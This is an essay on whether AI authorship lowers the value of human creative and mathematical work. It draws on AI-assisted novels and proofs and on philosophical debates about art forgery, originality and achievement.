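# Does machine authorship reduce the value of human creative and scientific achievement?

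## The question and the kinds of value at stake

Machine authorship means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced all or most of what is distinctive in a work or result, such as a novel, a picture or a proof. Some people who make such things feel that machine authorship reduces the value of human work in the same field. Philosophers raised a related question long ago when they asked why a perfect forgery should be worth less than the painting it copies. Their theories of achievement are also relevant to this worry. Psychologists have recently begun to measure how people's response to a work changes when they hear that AI made it.

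AI systems can now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that in 2026 they helped solve two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which people had previously solved one. AI also had some part in three of the four winning stories in the general division of Japan's 2026 Hoshi Shinichi award, according to Yu in *Award-Winning AI Literature*. An AI-generated manga led the ranking in a newcomers' contest until the publisher disqualified it, as Amber V reports in *Shonen Jump publisher disqualifies AI-generated manga*.

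### A novel and a theorem

In 2025 a web novel about an office worker whose modest magical skill is tidying up won the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award in a contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. Generative AI turned out to have produced most of the text. AlphaPolis changed its rules to exclude such works and cancelled the printed book and the manga adaptation, but the novel is still on its site, labelled as a contest winner, according to Zotomayor, in *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize*. One commenter under the article asks who cares, as long as the story is good, while another promises never to pick up anything that AI generated. Suppose that a reader who voted for the novel likes it less after hearing the news, even though the text has not changed since the vote.

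The theorem is Crouzeix's conjecture, a problem about matrices, which are square tables of numbers that can stand for operations such as rotating or stretching. The conjecture is that applying a polynomial p to a matrix A gives a matrix whose size is at most twice the largest absolute value of p on a certain region of the plane, called the numerical range of A. In symbols, ‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |p(z)|, where z ranges over that region. The hard part was proving that the factor could be as small as 2. Michel Crouzeix, who posed the problem, first proved the inequality with a factor of 11, and later, with César Palencia, lowered it to about 2.4.

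Felix Schwenninger of the University of Twente worked on the problem on and off for about ten years. He started in a hotel room at a conference, where he found a much simpler route to the 2.4 when he was meant to be preparing a talk, ter Denge reports in *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem*. On 27 July 2026 Shanmu Jin, a neurosurgery resident with little formal training in mathematics, posted a full proof. ChatGPT had produced the decisive part while working on its own for about sixteen hours, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What Does the AI Proof of Crouzeix’s Conjecture Mean for Research Mathematics?* The online encyclopedia MathWorld records that Crouzeix and two other specialists checked the proof. Schwenninger and Emiel Lorist of Delft published their own proof on 4 August. They had also used ChatGPT, which gave them an idea that fitted what Schwenninger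 already had.

### Five things that could lose value

If something lost value in these two cases, it matters what. There are at least five candidates.

| What could lose value | The novel | The theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The work or result | The text, the same before and after the news | The inequality and its proof |
| The activity of making it | Prompting, choosing and revising, where other entrants drafted | Years of trying, testing and refining ideas |
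| The maker's life | Whether having made the novel is something to look back on | Whether those years went into something worthwhile |
| The maker's standing | The prize, the book deal, a name as a writer | Being first, and other mathematicians' esteem |
| The audience's experience | A reader's pleasure, and any sense of contact with a writer | What other mathematicians enjoy and understand in following the proof |

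The five kinds of value can change independently. Crouzeix's inequality is equally true under Jin's name or Schwenninger's, but Schwenninger missed the credit for being first by eight days. He does not speak of wasted years. He told ter Denge that there was never going to be a void, and that another version of the conjecture is still open and tempting. He did regret the end of an era in which a mathematician could sit quietly and think about such problems. That is a loss to the activity of mathematics, and it also affects people who never worked on Crouzeix's conjecture.

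Much of the public grief over AI in mathematics is a mixture of this sort. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) lists bruised egos, a feeling of wasted years, lost status and resentment of an unfair competitor, then describes a concern he considers deeper. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, reads a letter of Archimedes about theorems left for later discoverers as if it were addressed to people like him, and he fears that machines are breaking into that conversation. Lost status is a matter of standing, while Strogatz's fear is partly about the activity and partly about the audience, since the readers of one proof are often the makers of the next.

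The value of a machine's work is also a separate question from its effect on the value of human work, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone may think the AlphaPolis novel is worth less than a human novel with the same words, yet see no reason why its existence should make the novels people wrote less valuable. It might even make them more precious by contrast. Conversely, a machine's proof could be as good as a person's, and for that very reason make the person's effort look pointless. Anyone who worries that machine authorship devalues human achievement therefore needs an argument for how the machine's work affects the value of the human work.

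### Value for its own sake and value as a means

In July 2026 Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had caused a crisis in the field's values. He advised stepping back to ask why people do mathematics in the first place (Howlett, 2026, *The summer AI ate math*).

Part of any answer will concern the instrumental value of mathematics, which is the value it has because of its results, as a drug has value because it cures. A thing has final value when it is worth something for its own sake. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, illustrates the difference with an old story about Euclid. A student asked Euclid what he would gain by learning geometry. Euclid had a servant give him three coins, since the student had to profit from what he learned, and threw him out.

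Most things worth having are valuable in both ways. Schwenninger says that the average person will notice little of the Crouzeix result but that the steps of the reasoning may help with other problems, which is an instrumental value, and he also calls it a fundamental solution, which sounds more like a final one. The distinction matters because machine authorship bears on the two differently. If AI designs a drug, the patient has no obvious reason to care who designed it so long as it works. Jeff Behrends, a Harvard philosopher who worries a good deal about AI in ordinary life, has no such worry about protein folding or drug discovery, as he says in Harvard Gazette's *What is creativity without sweat and tears?*

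Instrumental value also raises the question of who benefits. Howlett writes that any one of the AI results from the summer of 2026 could have secured a young mathematician a permanent academic job a few months earlier. Proofs were useful to science and helped the people who found them earn a living. Easily produced machine proofs could make proofs more useful to science while destroying their usefulness as a way to earn a living.

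Final value, the value something has for its own sake, is harder to define. People can value something in this way because of qualities that a perfect copy would lack. A family may treasure a grandmother's ring for its own sake because it was hers, and an identical ring from a shop would not replace it. Whether the history of a poem or a proof can matter in the same way is disputed, but the idea of final value does not rule it out.

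Activities and lives can have final value too. Behrends says that nearly all the main theories of a good life include hard work towards a goal, but for different reasons. On some theories the work matters because of the pleasure of reaching the goal, on others because the person gets what they wanted, and on others because the work and its success are good for the person however they feel. A machine that provides the pleasure without the work leaves out nothing of value on the first kind of theory, but it leaves out the main good on the last.

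### Value and opinion

People's opinion of a work's value can change while the work stays the same. In 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story. AI-detection software then flagged almost all of it, Kundizeza denied having used AI, and the prize opened a review, as Yu recounts. He has since been cleared, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The accusation and the clearing of his name could each change what people thought of the story, but neither changed its text or who had written it. So even if a story's value depends on having a human author, this story's value stayed the same throughout.

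Strong feelings are therefore evidence to weigh, but they conflict. Thompson reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, said after a batch of OpenAI proofs in October that the company had "annihilated" his field. That same month, the mathematician who writes the blog Xena expressed extreme excitement about the future of the subject in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). One of them may be mistaken, or Duminil-Copin may be looking at an activity he loved while the Xena blogger is looking at results and what people could do with them.

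Value is harder to separate from opinion when the value lies in the audience's experience. If a reader stops enjoying a novel on learning that AI wrote it, the enjoyment is gone, even if the reader had a poor reason for turning against the book. That loss is weak evidence that the book itself is any worse.

### How much the machine did

AI involvement comes in degrees, and much of it falls short of machine authorship. At the low end, the system corrects what a person has written. Luke Stoffel used ChatGPT for grammar and structural scaffolding in a memoir that won a silver medal from an American publishers' association in 2026, and one of that year's winning Hoshi stories apparently took only the name of an invented disease from AI. Yu's list includes both cases. Rie Kudan, who won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious, in 2024, said that a small part of her novel came word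 for word from ChatGPT (Smithsonian magazine, *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel*). She first estimated that part at 5 per cent, and later at about one page in 143.

Further along, the machine drafts and the person rewrites. For another of the 2026 Hoshi winners ChatGPT produced the initial material, and the author, Rino Takinouchi, repaired its pronouns and its logic, changed the ending and added new scientific matter. Then there is *The Land of Machine Memories*, which took a second prize in a Chinese science-fiction contest. There AI supplied the title, the prose, the pictures and even the pen name over 66 rounds of prompting, and the person behind it, Shen Yang, did some editing, as Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024) also notes. (The prize was less grand than it sounds: 18 stories shared it.)

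People's share of the work varies in science too. Lorist and Schwenninger took one idea from ChatGPT and fitted it into years of their own work. Four physicists relied on AI for more. One OpenAI model proposed an answer to their problem, another proved it correct after running for 12 hours, and the four then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and turning them into a paper, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). A person may also do little more than ask. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how a straightforward query to a chatbot was enough to settle the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry.

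The definition refers to what is distinctive in a work because the number of words a machine contributed does not show where along this range machine authorship begins. Kudan used ChatGPT's sentences for the replies of an AI in her novel, so even the copied page serves her design. In a proof, by contrast, a single suggested step can be the one that everybody had missed. The definition leaves hard cases in the middle, including that of the four physicists, where people who agree on every fact about how the work was made may still disagree about whose work it is.

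### Ways in which value could be lost

Machine authorship could lower value in at least six ways. They are separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

Machine authorship might reduce a work's value by changing its origin. If value depends partly on where a work came from, two identical texts can differ in worth because a person wrote one and a machine generated the other. Machine authorship might also reduce the value of an achievement by making it less difficult. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, solved the problem by asking ChatGPT. Perhaps hard feats are valuable partly because they are hard, and perhaps they stop being hard, in the sense that matters, once anyone with a subscription can get the same result.

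Rank depends on comparison with others. In a post cited in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, describes human mathematicians as "dethroned" and says he does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. A proof that is as good and as hard to find as before might still be worth less to its maker if a machine could have done it better.

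Then there is the maker's share in the work. A person who contributes less may deserve less credit, and may have achieved less. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its $1 million for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic found with the company's Claude system. Its president says that the prize rules date from before AI, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

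People could fail to gain understanding even where credit is not an issue. The mathematician Bill Thurston held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves, a remark Bessis (2026) quotes at the start of *The fall of the theorem economy*. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, mathematicians had learned very little from it, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. On Thurston's view, a correct proof that nobody can learn from has not yet served most of its purpose.

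Finally, the loss may come through the audience's response. Experimenters study this by showing people the same work with and without a label saying that AI made it, and comparing the ratings. Lower ratings could mean less pleasure for the audience and less income for the maker, whether or not the work is worse.

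## Why a perfect copy may be worth less than the original

Philosophers have mostly used forged paintings to test the idea that a work's value depends on its origin. Imagine a Rembrandt hanging beside a copy that nobody can tell from it by eye. A short argument seems to show that the two are equally good:

1. The two pictures look the same.
2. The aesthetic value of a picture, its worth as an object of perception and appreciation, depends only on how it looks.
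3. Therefore the two pictures have the same aesthetic value.

The conclusion follows from the premises, yet hardly any museum would agree to a swap. The second premise comes from formalism, the view that only a picture's visible properties count towards its aesthetic value. In *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, Irvin (2007) names the critics Clive Bell and Roger Fry as two of formalism's chief advocates and quotes the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, who could not see how two objects that look alike to the naked eye could differ greatly in aesthetic value. As Kulka (2005) notes in *Forgeries and art evaluation*, this reasoning excludes originality, because nobody can tell which of two identical pictures came first by looking at them.

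### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

Han van Meegeren tried to make a career as a painter in the Netherlands under his own name before he turned to forging old masters. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius declared one of van Meegeren's forgeries, *Supper at Emmaus*, "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft" and praised its profound understanding of the Bible story, as Hyde (2024) recounts in *Forging Artistic Value*. According to Negrich (2011) in *Philosophy of Art Forgeries*, one of van Meegeren's supposed motives was to force his critics to admit either that their judgement was fallible or that he was as great as Vermeer. He confessed in 1945, after the Dutch authorities accused him of selling a Vermeer to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and said in his defence that he had painted it himself.

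The fakes' faults are now easy to find. Irvin mentions limp hands, light from inconsistent directions, and deep-set eyes like those in photographs of 1930s celebrities. She thinks the period touches helped the fakes pass as genuine, because critics of the 1930s admired these touches without recognizing them as products of their own time.

*Supper at Emmaus* was a new composition in Vermeer's style, not a copy of any one painting. It still raises the puzzle, because the canvas looked no different after the confession. A reader who voted for the AlphaPolis novel and then learned that AI had written most of it is in much the same position.

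### Koestler and Lessing

The writer Arthur Koestler accepted the argument's conclusion. He gave the example of painted saints in Lübeck that were believed to be medieval until it emerged that a man called Malskat had painted them. Koestler thought this made them no less beautiful. He regarded originality as the mark of genius, but he compared it to opening up new territory, which afterwards belongs to everybody. On this view, it is irrelevant that a picture is a forgery. Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* describes this view and attacks it, arguing that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved.

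Alfred Lessing likewise held, in 1965, that forgery makes no difference to aesthetic value, but he still thought something was wrong with van Meegeren's forged Vermeers. Vermeer's way of painting was new in the seventeenth century, and a picture painted the same way in the 1930s adds nothing new to art, however beautiful it is. Lessing judged originality in this sense across the whole output of an artist or school rather than picture by picture. He concluded that forgeries lack artistic integrity because their style does not fit their date.

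Irvin gives two counterexamples. If Georges Braque had passed off his Cubist paintings as Picassos, they would have been forgeries in a style that fitted their date. The artists Komar and Melamid openly borrow past styles to comment on the history of art, and this is not a fault in their work. These cases refute the claim about style and date, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about originality, because Braque's mislabelled paintings would still have been original and a borrowed style can serve an original idea. An honest imitation that adds nothing also lacks the originality Lessing found missing in van Meegeren's Vermeers, so this defect is not peculiar to forgery.

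The history of *Supper at Emmaus* complicates Koestler's argument. The limp hands were already there in 1937, when experts believed the painting was a Vermeer and admired it. If what people see in a picture depends partly on what they believe about it, then how it looks is a less fixed basis for value than Koestler assumes.

### Goodman on looking and copying

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman based his answer on this link between knowing and seeing. Suppose you can see no difference between two pictures, but laboratory tests have shown which one is the copy. You now know that there may be a difference you could learn to see. That gives you a reason to compare the pictures closely, and looking at them becomes practice in telling them apart. Because the knowledge changes how you look, Goodman concluded that the pictures already differ aesthetically for you.

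As Irvin stresses, he did not conclude that the copy is worse. It could be better. Hyde, for example, considers Rembrandt's copy of a Pieter Lastman painting aesthetically superior to the original.

Goodman's reasoning depends on there being a difference that viewers could learn to see. The philosopher Gregory Currie imagined a machine that copies paintings molecule by molecule, so that nobody could ever learn to tell its copies from the originals. Goodman could reply that viewers can't know by looking that a copy is perfect, and van Meegeren's fakes show how much confident viewers can miss. This is a good reason for museums to be careful, but it gives no reason to think that a perfect copy differs aesthetically from its original, and Hyde defines a perfect copy as one with no aesthetic difference.

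The problem hardly arises in literature and music. Goodman called an art autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005). Painting is autographic. Etching is too, because every original must come from the artist's own plate, even though there can be many originals. Literature and music are allographic, which means that any correct copy of a novel is the novel, and any performance that follows the score is a performance of the work. The difference comes from notation. An alphabet determines which features of a page matter, so a copyist can reproduce all of them, whereas the slightest difference in a painted line may matter.

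Writers can still forge new works. In the eighteenth century James Macpherson published his own poems as the work of an ancient bard called Ossian, and Negrich lists the philosopher David Hume among the people Macpherson fooled. Peter Lamarque, drawing on Goodman's distinction, argues that no one can forge a literary work that already exists, because any attempt would only produce another copy. *Literary Indiscernibles, Referential Forgery, and the Possibility of Allographic Art* rejects his argument.

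For machine authorship, the more important question is whether two authors who independently write the same words have written the same work. Jorge Luis Borges invented a Frenchman, Pierre Menard, who sets out to write *Don Quixote* again, word for word, without copying it. Goodman held that Menard produced another copy of Cervantes' book. By the same reasoning, if a person had happened to write the AlphaPolis novel word for word, it would be the same novel, and neither version would be better. Jerrold Levinson's work on music suggests a different answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a work is a text as someone presented it in a particular setting, the same words from a different source could be a different work, which might be better or worse.

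### Walton's categories

Walton (1970), in *Categories of Art*, argued that what people see in a work depends on the kind of work they see it as. Some features are standard for a category, such as flatness in a painting. Others are variable, such as a painting's colours, and others count against membership, such as an object sticking out of the canvas. Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects*, describes Walton's best-known example, an imagined society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* that stick out from the surface in different ways. People there would take the colours and shapes for granted and notice the flatness of Picasso's version. They might find it cold and lifeless, while viewers used to paintings find it violent and disturbing.

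Walton did not think both judgements were right. A work has the aesthetic qualities that people perceive when they see it in a correct category, and four considerations help to decide which category that is:

- how many of the category's standard features the work has;
- whether the work is better when seen that way;
- whether the artist meant people to see it that way;
- whether the artist's society recognised the category.

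Two of these concern the work's history, which nobody can determine just by looking at it. The theory explains van Meegeren's case well. Hollow eyes are startling in a seventeenth-century painting but ordinary in one from the 1930s, so the date affects whether the painting is bold or merely fashionable.

Walton's account explains less well why a perfect copy may be worth less than the original. In 2020 he answered critics in the symposium that Cavedon-Taylor introduces in *“Categories of Art” at 50*, and allowed that it can be correct to hear music as composed by Brahms even if Brahms did not compose it. If the same is true of pictures, it may be correct to see a perfect copy of a Vermeer as a Vermeer, and the copy then has every aesthetic quality of the original. Walton adds that people value authenticity for its own sake, but he does not count this as an aesthetic value if the aesthetic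 is closely tied to perception.

Nick Zangwill rejects the general claim about categories. He says that people who call *Guernica* lifeless "for a guernica" are comparing it with livelier things, and that the comparison doesn't change how lively it actually is. Savčić replies that this would place every artwork on a single scale of liveliness, which is hard to believe. Zangwill's view is more plausible for balance or delicacy than for qualities such as boldness or triteness, which already involve a comparison with other works.

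Daniel Nathan accepts that categories matter but thinks a work's own features are enough to pick the right one. He argues that a sensitive critic could have worked out from the notes alone that Schoenberg's first twelve-tone pieces needed a category of their own. Walton answered that a work's features fit endless categories, including absurd ones. A piece by Stravinsky, for instance, belongs to the class of works whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals are major seconds. Walton thinks only history and intention can rule such categories out.

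### Whether the two can be compared

Mark Sagoff went further and denied that anyone can compare a forgery with an original aesthetically. He argued that to call something skilful is to call it skilful for its kind. A Vermeer may be skilful for a Vermeer and a fake may be skilful for a forgery, but asking which is more skilful would be like asking whether a Florentine portrait is more skilful than a jailbreak. Art historians mostly classify works by period and place, and none of their categories includes both Vermeers and Vermeer forgeries.

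Irvin answers that people compare works across such categories all the time. Someone who calls Matisse a better colourist than Rembrandt may be wrong, but the claim makes sense, and Sagoff himself found it illuminating to read *King Lear* beside Beckett. Comparing an original with its copy can even work like a controlled experiment, by showing which small differences account for the original's effect. Her objection is convincing, but even without it, Sagoff's view would not support a loss of value, because if two things cannot be compared, neither is worth less than the other.

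### Aesthetic and artistic value

Tomas Kulka accepts the argument about the perfect copy but denies that it settles what the copy is worth. He distinguishes a work's aesthetic value, which depends on what can be seen in it, from its artistic value, which depends on its place in the history of art. His main example is *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*. Few people liked it when Picasso painted it in 1907, yet it now appears in almost every survey of twentieth-century art. Kulka argues that the painting is important more for how it changed art than for how pleasing it is to look at. A perfect copy would look just as good but would not have changed art.

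This answer gives the clearest reason for ranking the copy lower, and it explains why museums refuse to swap without accusing them of snobbery. But artistic value is hard to separate from aesthetic value. Irvin points to Elaine Sturtevant, who made very close copies of Warhol's works. A Sturtevant may express different ideas from the Warhol it resembles, and Irvin regards the value of expressed ideas as aesthetic, as it is in literature. Hyde defends the distinction, but it takes him some effort to explain why rubble in photographs of an earthquake is poignant. He attributes the poignancy to what homes and lives mean to people, not to anything visible. Dominic Lopes has even suggested that no coherent and interesting idea of artistic value may remain once aesthetic value is removed.

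Even if the distinction holds, a forgery can acquire artistic value of its own. Van Meegeren became famous, the prices of his works rose, and his son Jacques forged them. Hyde thinks *Supper at Emmaus* has earned a place in art history as a famous fake.

In his 1930s essay on art in the age of mechanical reproduction, Walter Benjamin wrote that even the best reproduction lacks the original's "aura", its unique existence in one place with one history. He thought mass reproduction weakens this aura, and he partly welcomed the change because it freed art from its roots in ritual. But people's sense of an aura may come from their belief that a work is the original. Thieves took the *Mona Lisa* from the Louvre in 1911, and Negrich mentions a popular story that only a copy came back. If it were true, visitors would have been in awe of a copy for more than a century.

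### Damage to the understanding of other works

Irvin thinks all these accounts wrongly confine the harm to the forged picture. People learn to judge art gradually, starting from artists and critics they have reason to trust. Someone who admires Cézanne's light but is puzzled by how differently he treats trees and buildings may assume for now that he knew what he was doing, and keep looking until the difference makes sense. Irvin calls this bootstrapping. A forger exploits that trust by attaching a great name to features that do not deserve it.

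Van Meegeren forged paintings by Vermeer, Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch. Until the forgeries were exposed, the three painters seemed to share mannerisms that were actually van Meegeren's. Critics who mistook his 1930s touches for Vermeer's also had a false reason to admire the same touches elsewhere. Removing the fakes from display does not immediately correct these errors, because people may keep the mistaken beliefs without remembering where they got them. Irvin therefore recommends continuing to study exposed forgeries, which can teach viewers how their own period influences their taste.

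Her account explains why an undetected forgery is harmful better than it explains why the picture itself is worth less. She concedes that a forgery with no tell-tale features may do little damage. The harm also comes from the false belief, whether or not there is a forger. Hyde imagines scholars making an honest mistake and crediting an ancient statue to the sculptor Polykleitos, which would mislead students of Greek sculpture as much as a forgery would.

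### What carries over to AI

An openly labelled AI picture deceives nobody about its origin and usually copies no single painting, so Irvin's argument does not apply to labelled work. It does apply when an AI work passes for a human one, even if nobody meant to deceive. Before the news came out, a critic who used the AlphaPolis novel as evidence of where young Japanese writers were heading would have been misled in the way she describes.

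Goodman's argument still applies when a picture is labelled as machine-made, but it supports only a difference between the copy and the original, not a lower value for the copy. Knowing that a machine made a picture is a reason to look at it differently, and looking more closely could reveal merits as well as faults.

Savčić applies Walton's theory to AICAN, a system from Rutgers University that learned from more than 80,000 images of Western art. Its training rewarded pictures that resembled art in general and penalised those that clearly belonged to an established style. In a test by its makers, 75 per cent of participants could not reliably tell its images from human works. Savčić argues that these images satisfy Walton's first two considerations but not the two historical ones, since AICAN has no intentions and its new images belong to no recognised category. On this view, if one viewer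 finds such an image vivid and another finds it cold, neither is right. She would class it as an aesthetic object, like a cloud or a mountain, rather than an artwork.

Her conclusion applies only to images that no person has modified. It would not extend to Shen Yang's science-fiction story, which had a person's intention behind it and belonged to an established genre. "AI image" could also become a recognised category of its own. Even where Savčić is right, an image is no less beautiful for lacking a correct interpretation, just as a mountain is no less worth looking at.

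Lessing and Kulka do give reasons to value some AI works less, but only artistically. A picture that imitates a familiar style adds nothing to the history of art, whether a person or an AI made it. An AI work that did something new would not have this defect. Machine origin can even add historical interest, which may partly explain why *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, an early AI picture, sold for $432,500 at Christie's in 2018.

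None of this yet makes human work worth less. Vermeer was still first, whatever van Meegeren did three centuries later, and a machine that imitates an illustrator's style doesn't make the pictures she has already made less original. Imitation is more likely to affect how people see new work. Irvin quotes T. S. Eliot's claim that a really new work slightly alters the value of every earlier one. On Walton's theory, a mass of unoriginal works might do something similar. If polished AI images became common enough, a polished human picture would look ordinary, while a rough one might look more expressive than before. That impression would be mistaken for a picture from 1990, since Walton's historical considerations favour the categories of its own time, but it could be correct for a picture painted next year.

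## Art as something done: what follows for works made by machines

Goodman and Walton both held that knowing a picture's history can change how people see it. Dutton, writing in 1979, thought the history matters for a simpler reason. A work of art is something that somebody did, and people who admire it are partly admiring what the person did. He could therefore explain what is wrong with a forgery without finding any fault in how it looks. His argument runs roughly as follows:

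1. Every work of art results from a performance, meaning a human activity that can succeed or fail.
2. To appreciate the work, people have to grasp what the artist did and under what limits.
3. People who take a forgery for the real thing are wrong about what its maker did.
4. They therefore cannot properly appreciate it until they learn that it is a forgery.

The first step sounds odd for painting because the activity and the work are not the same thing, as they are in dance, and the painter has usually finished long before anybody looks. Dutton replies that a painting is still the end product of someone solving problems and making do with the materials at hand. Painters of the Madonna in fifteenth-century Italy, for example, had to give her a red robe and a blue cloak, which put a warm colour next to a cold one. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and toned it down with grey, while Filippino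 Lippi covered the whole robe with the cloak. A viewer who doesn't know the rule can enjoy the colours but will not see them as the solution to a problem.

### A fast pianist, a natural object and a song

Lessing claimed that forgery is possible in the creative arts but not in the performing arts. Dutton answers with the example of a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*, a set of very difficult piano pieces. The speed and control thrill a listener called Smith, until his friend Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith then loses his enthusiasm. Since Smith can't hear any difference, Koestler would have to call him a snob, or at least confused. Dutton thinks Smith has a point, because Smith believed he was hearing somebody play that fast, and part of what counts as achievement in playing Liszt is that the pianist's ten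 fingers produce the music.

In the next example, from the American philosopher John Dewey, you enjoy an object that you take for a primitive artefact, and then learn that it is an accidental product of nature. According to Dutton, you could still call the object angular, jagged or fragile, and perhaps even graceful, but you could no longer call it "energetic", "restless", "economical", "witty" or well wrought. You might enjoy it as much as before, but admiring it would be harder, because admiration includes esteem for what somebody did.

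Schubert's song "Erlkönig" (1815) sets a poem by Goethe about a father riding through the night with his terrified child. Schubert had to handle three voices and a story that grows steadily darker. Dutton mentions the shrill minor ninths, a harsh interval, to which the child cries "Mein Vater", and the turns into major keys that make the song more sinister rather than brighter. A listener could enjoy all this just as sound, as one might enjoy the shape of a piece of driftwood. But the song is also Schubert's way of setting a poem that composers set perhaps fifty times in the nineteenth century. Dutton thinks appreciating the song involves both enjoying the sound and recognizing what Schubert did with the poem.

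His emphasis on achievement leads to different judgments than Lessing's emphasis on originality. A musician who promises an improvisation and then plays a piece he prepared copies nobody but misleads the audience about what he is doing. If some decent stanzas by Keats turned out to be Shelley's, readers might have little to reconsider, because the achievement would be much the same. The AlphaPolis novel resembles the false improvisation. Nobody borrowed another writer's name, but readers presumably assumed that the person who entered the novel had written it.

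Dutton allows that a forgery can have value. Van Meegeren painted convincing imitations of seventeenth-century Dutch pictures in the twentieth century, and Dutton calls this achievement "far from negligible". It was a different kind of achievement from Vermeer's, and people could judge it only once they knew the pictures were modern imitations.

### Two objections

A formalist would reply that we experience art aesthetically through sights and sounds, and that these are the same before and after Jones speaks. Dutton retorts that nobody has such pure experiences, except "infants perhaps". He exaggerates, since people hum tunes from the radio with no idea who wrote them or how. But he never denied that people can still enjoy the sounds after hearing what Jones says. He and the formalist disagree about whether admiring what the artist did is part of appreciating the work. Dutton tries to settle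 this by appealing to the concept of art, which he thinks includes a reference to origins in every culture. Even if he is right, a reader who only wants a good story can stop calling the AI novel "art" and still enjoy reading it.

Irvin accepts that achievement matters but doubts that it matters as much as Dutton supposes. She imagines a painter with failing sight who works through a small magnifying glass and has to hold the details of the rest of the canvas in memory. The painter overcomes an obstacle that someone with normal sight would not face. Irvin finds this poignant but sees no reason to call the painting better. If critics had long complained that two parts of the picture clash in style, the painter's eyesight would explain the clash and they might blame her less for it, but it would still be a flaw.

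Irvin doubts that Dutton could dismiss Beethoven's deafness as a private difficulty that doesn't count, because one of Dutton's own examples is a painter who has to give some unity to a family portrait after the duke insists on including his hunting dogs.

Dutton could perhaps do this by counting the problems that a work visibly solves and ignoring hardships that only its maker felt. The dogs are in the finished portrait, where anyone can see how the painter dealt with them, just as anyone can hear how Schubert dealt with the three voices. Nothing in the other painting shows the magnifying glass, except perhaps the flaw. But Smith cannot hear ten fingers on the recording either, so Dutton would have to add that physical feats matter in piano playing, as they do in athletics, and less in painting. On this version of his view, an AI picture is not worse merely because it was easy to make.

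### When the artwork is the action

Two philosophers went further than Dutton and identified the artwork with the artist's action. Gregory Currie proposed in 1989 that a work is an action type, which more than one person can perform, as two people can dance the same step. David Davies argued in 2004 that it is an action token, one particular action by one artist. *David Davies, Art as Performance* (Stecker and Dilworth, 2005) reviews his theory. On his view, people look at the canvas called *Guernica* to appreciate the work, but the work itself is what Picasso did in painting it.

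Davies points out that an artist's aims can affect how people judge a work even when the artist failed to achieve them. Stecker agrees but thinks this is true of most things people make. People judge sports cars and family cars by different standards because their makers had different aims, but they are still judging the cars. Stock, in *On Davies' argument from relational properties*, similarly argues that the properties Davies assigns to the artist's performance can belong to its product. Dilworth argues that Picasso might have painted *Guernica* a week later, and it would have been the same painting. On the usual view of actions, though, his brushstrokes would then have been different actions, so the painting can't be identical with them.

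These objections are strong. On Davies's view, a picture with no artist's action behind it is not an artwork at all. If he is wrong, it may still be one, and people can ask what anyone achieved in making it.

### Three ways to understand an AI picture

In August 2022 Jason Allen won a prize for amateur digital art at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He had generated the picture with Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into images. The news caused a lot of anger, although the category had only 21 entrants and the prize was $300. According to Cross's *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, Allen spent hours refining his description, edited the result in Photoshop and had it printed on canvas. He signed it "Jason M Allen via Midjourney". The judges had not known that he used AI, but said they would have given him the prize anyway. Cross therefore finds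 it debatable whether Allen meant to mislead anyone, and turns to Dutton's question of what the artist achieved.

The answer depends on what the picture is most like. It might be like Dewey's natural object, or like the speeded-up Liszt, which took real skill but not the kind Smith thought he heard. Or it might be a collaboration, like a painting by an artist with studio assistants. Dutton's test of which words people can still use gives a different result in each case.

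| The picture is like | "Graceful" | "Witty" | "Economical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A natural object | Survives | Lost, because nobody made a joke | Lost, because nobody was sparing with the means |
| An engineered recording | Survives | Survives only if the joke was in the request | Applies at most to the request or the program |
| A collaboration | Survives | Survives if the person thought of the joke, or noticed it in an image and kept it | Survives if the person cut the picture down to what it needed |

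The comparison with a natural object is close to Savčić's view of the AICAN images, and it suits a system that runs by itself with nobody choosing among the results. But such images are not accidents. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who compares an AI system to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When somebody strums the guitar, it is not luck that the notes harmonise, even if the player had no particular harmony in mind. Training on human pictures tunes an image generator in a similar way.

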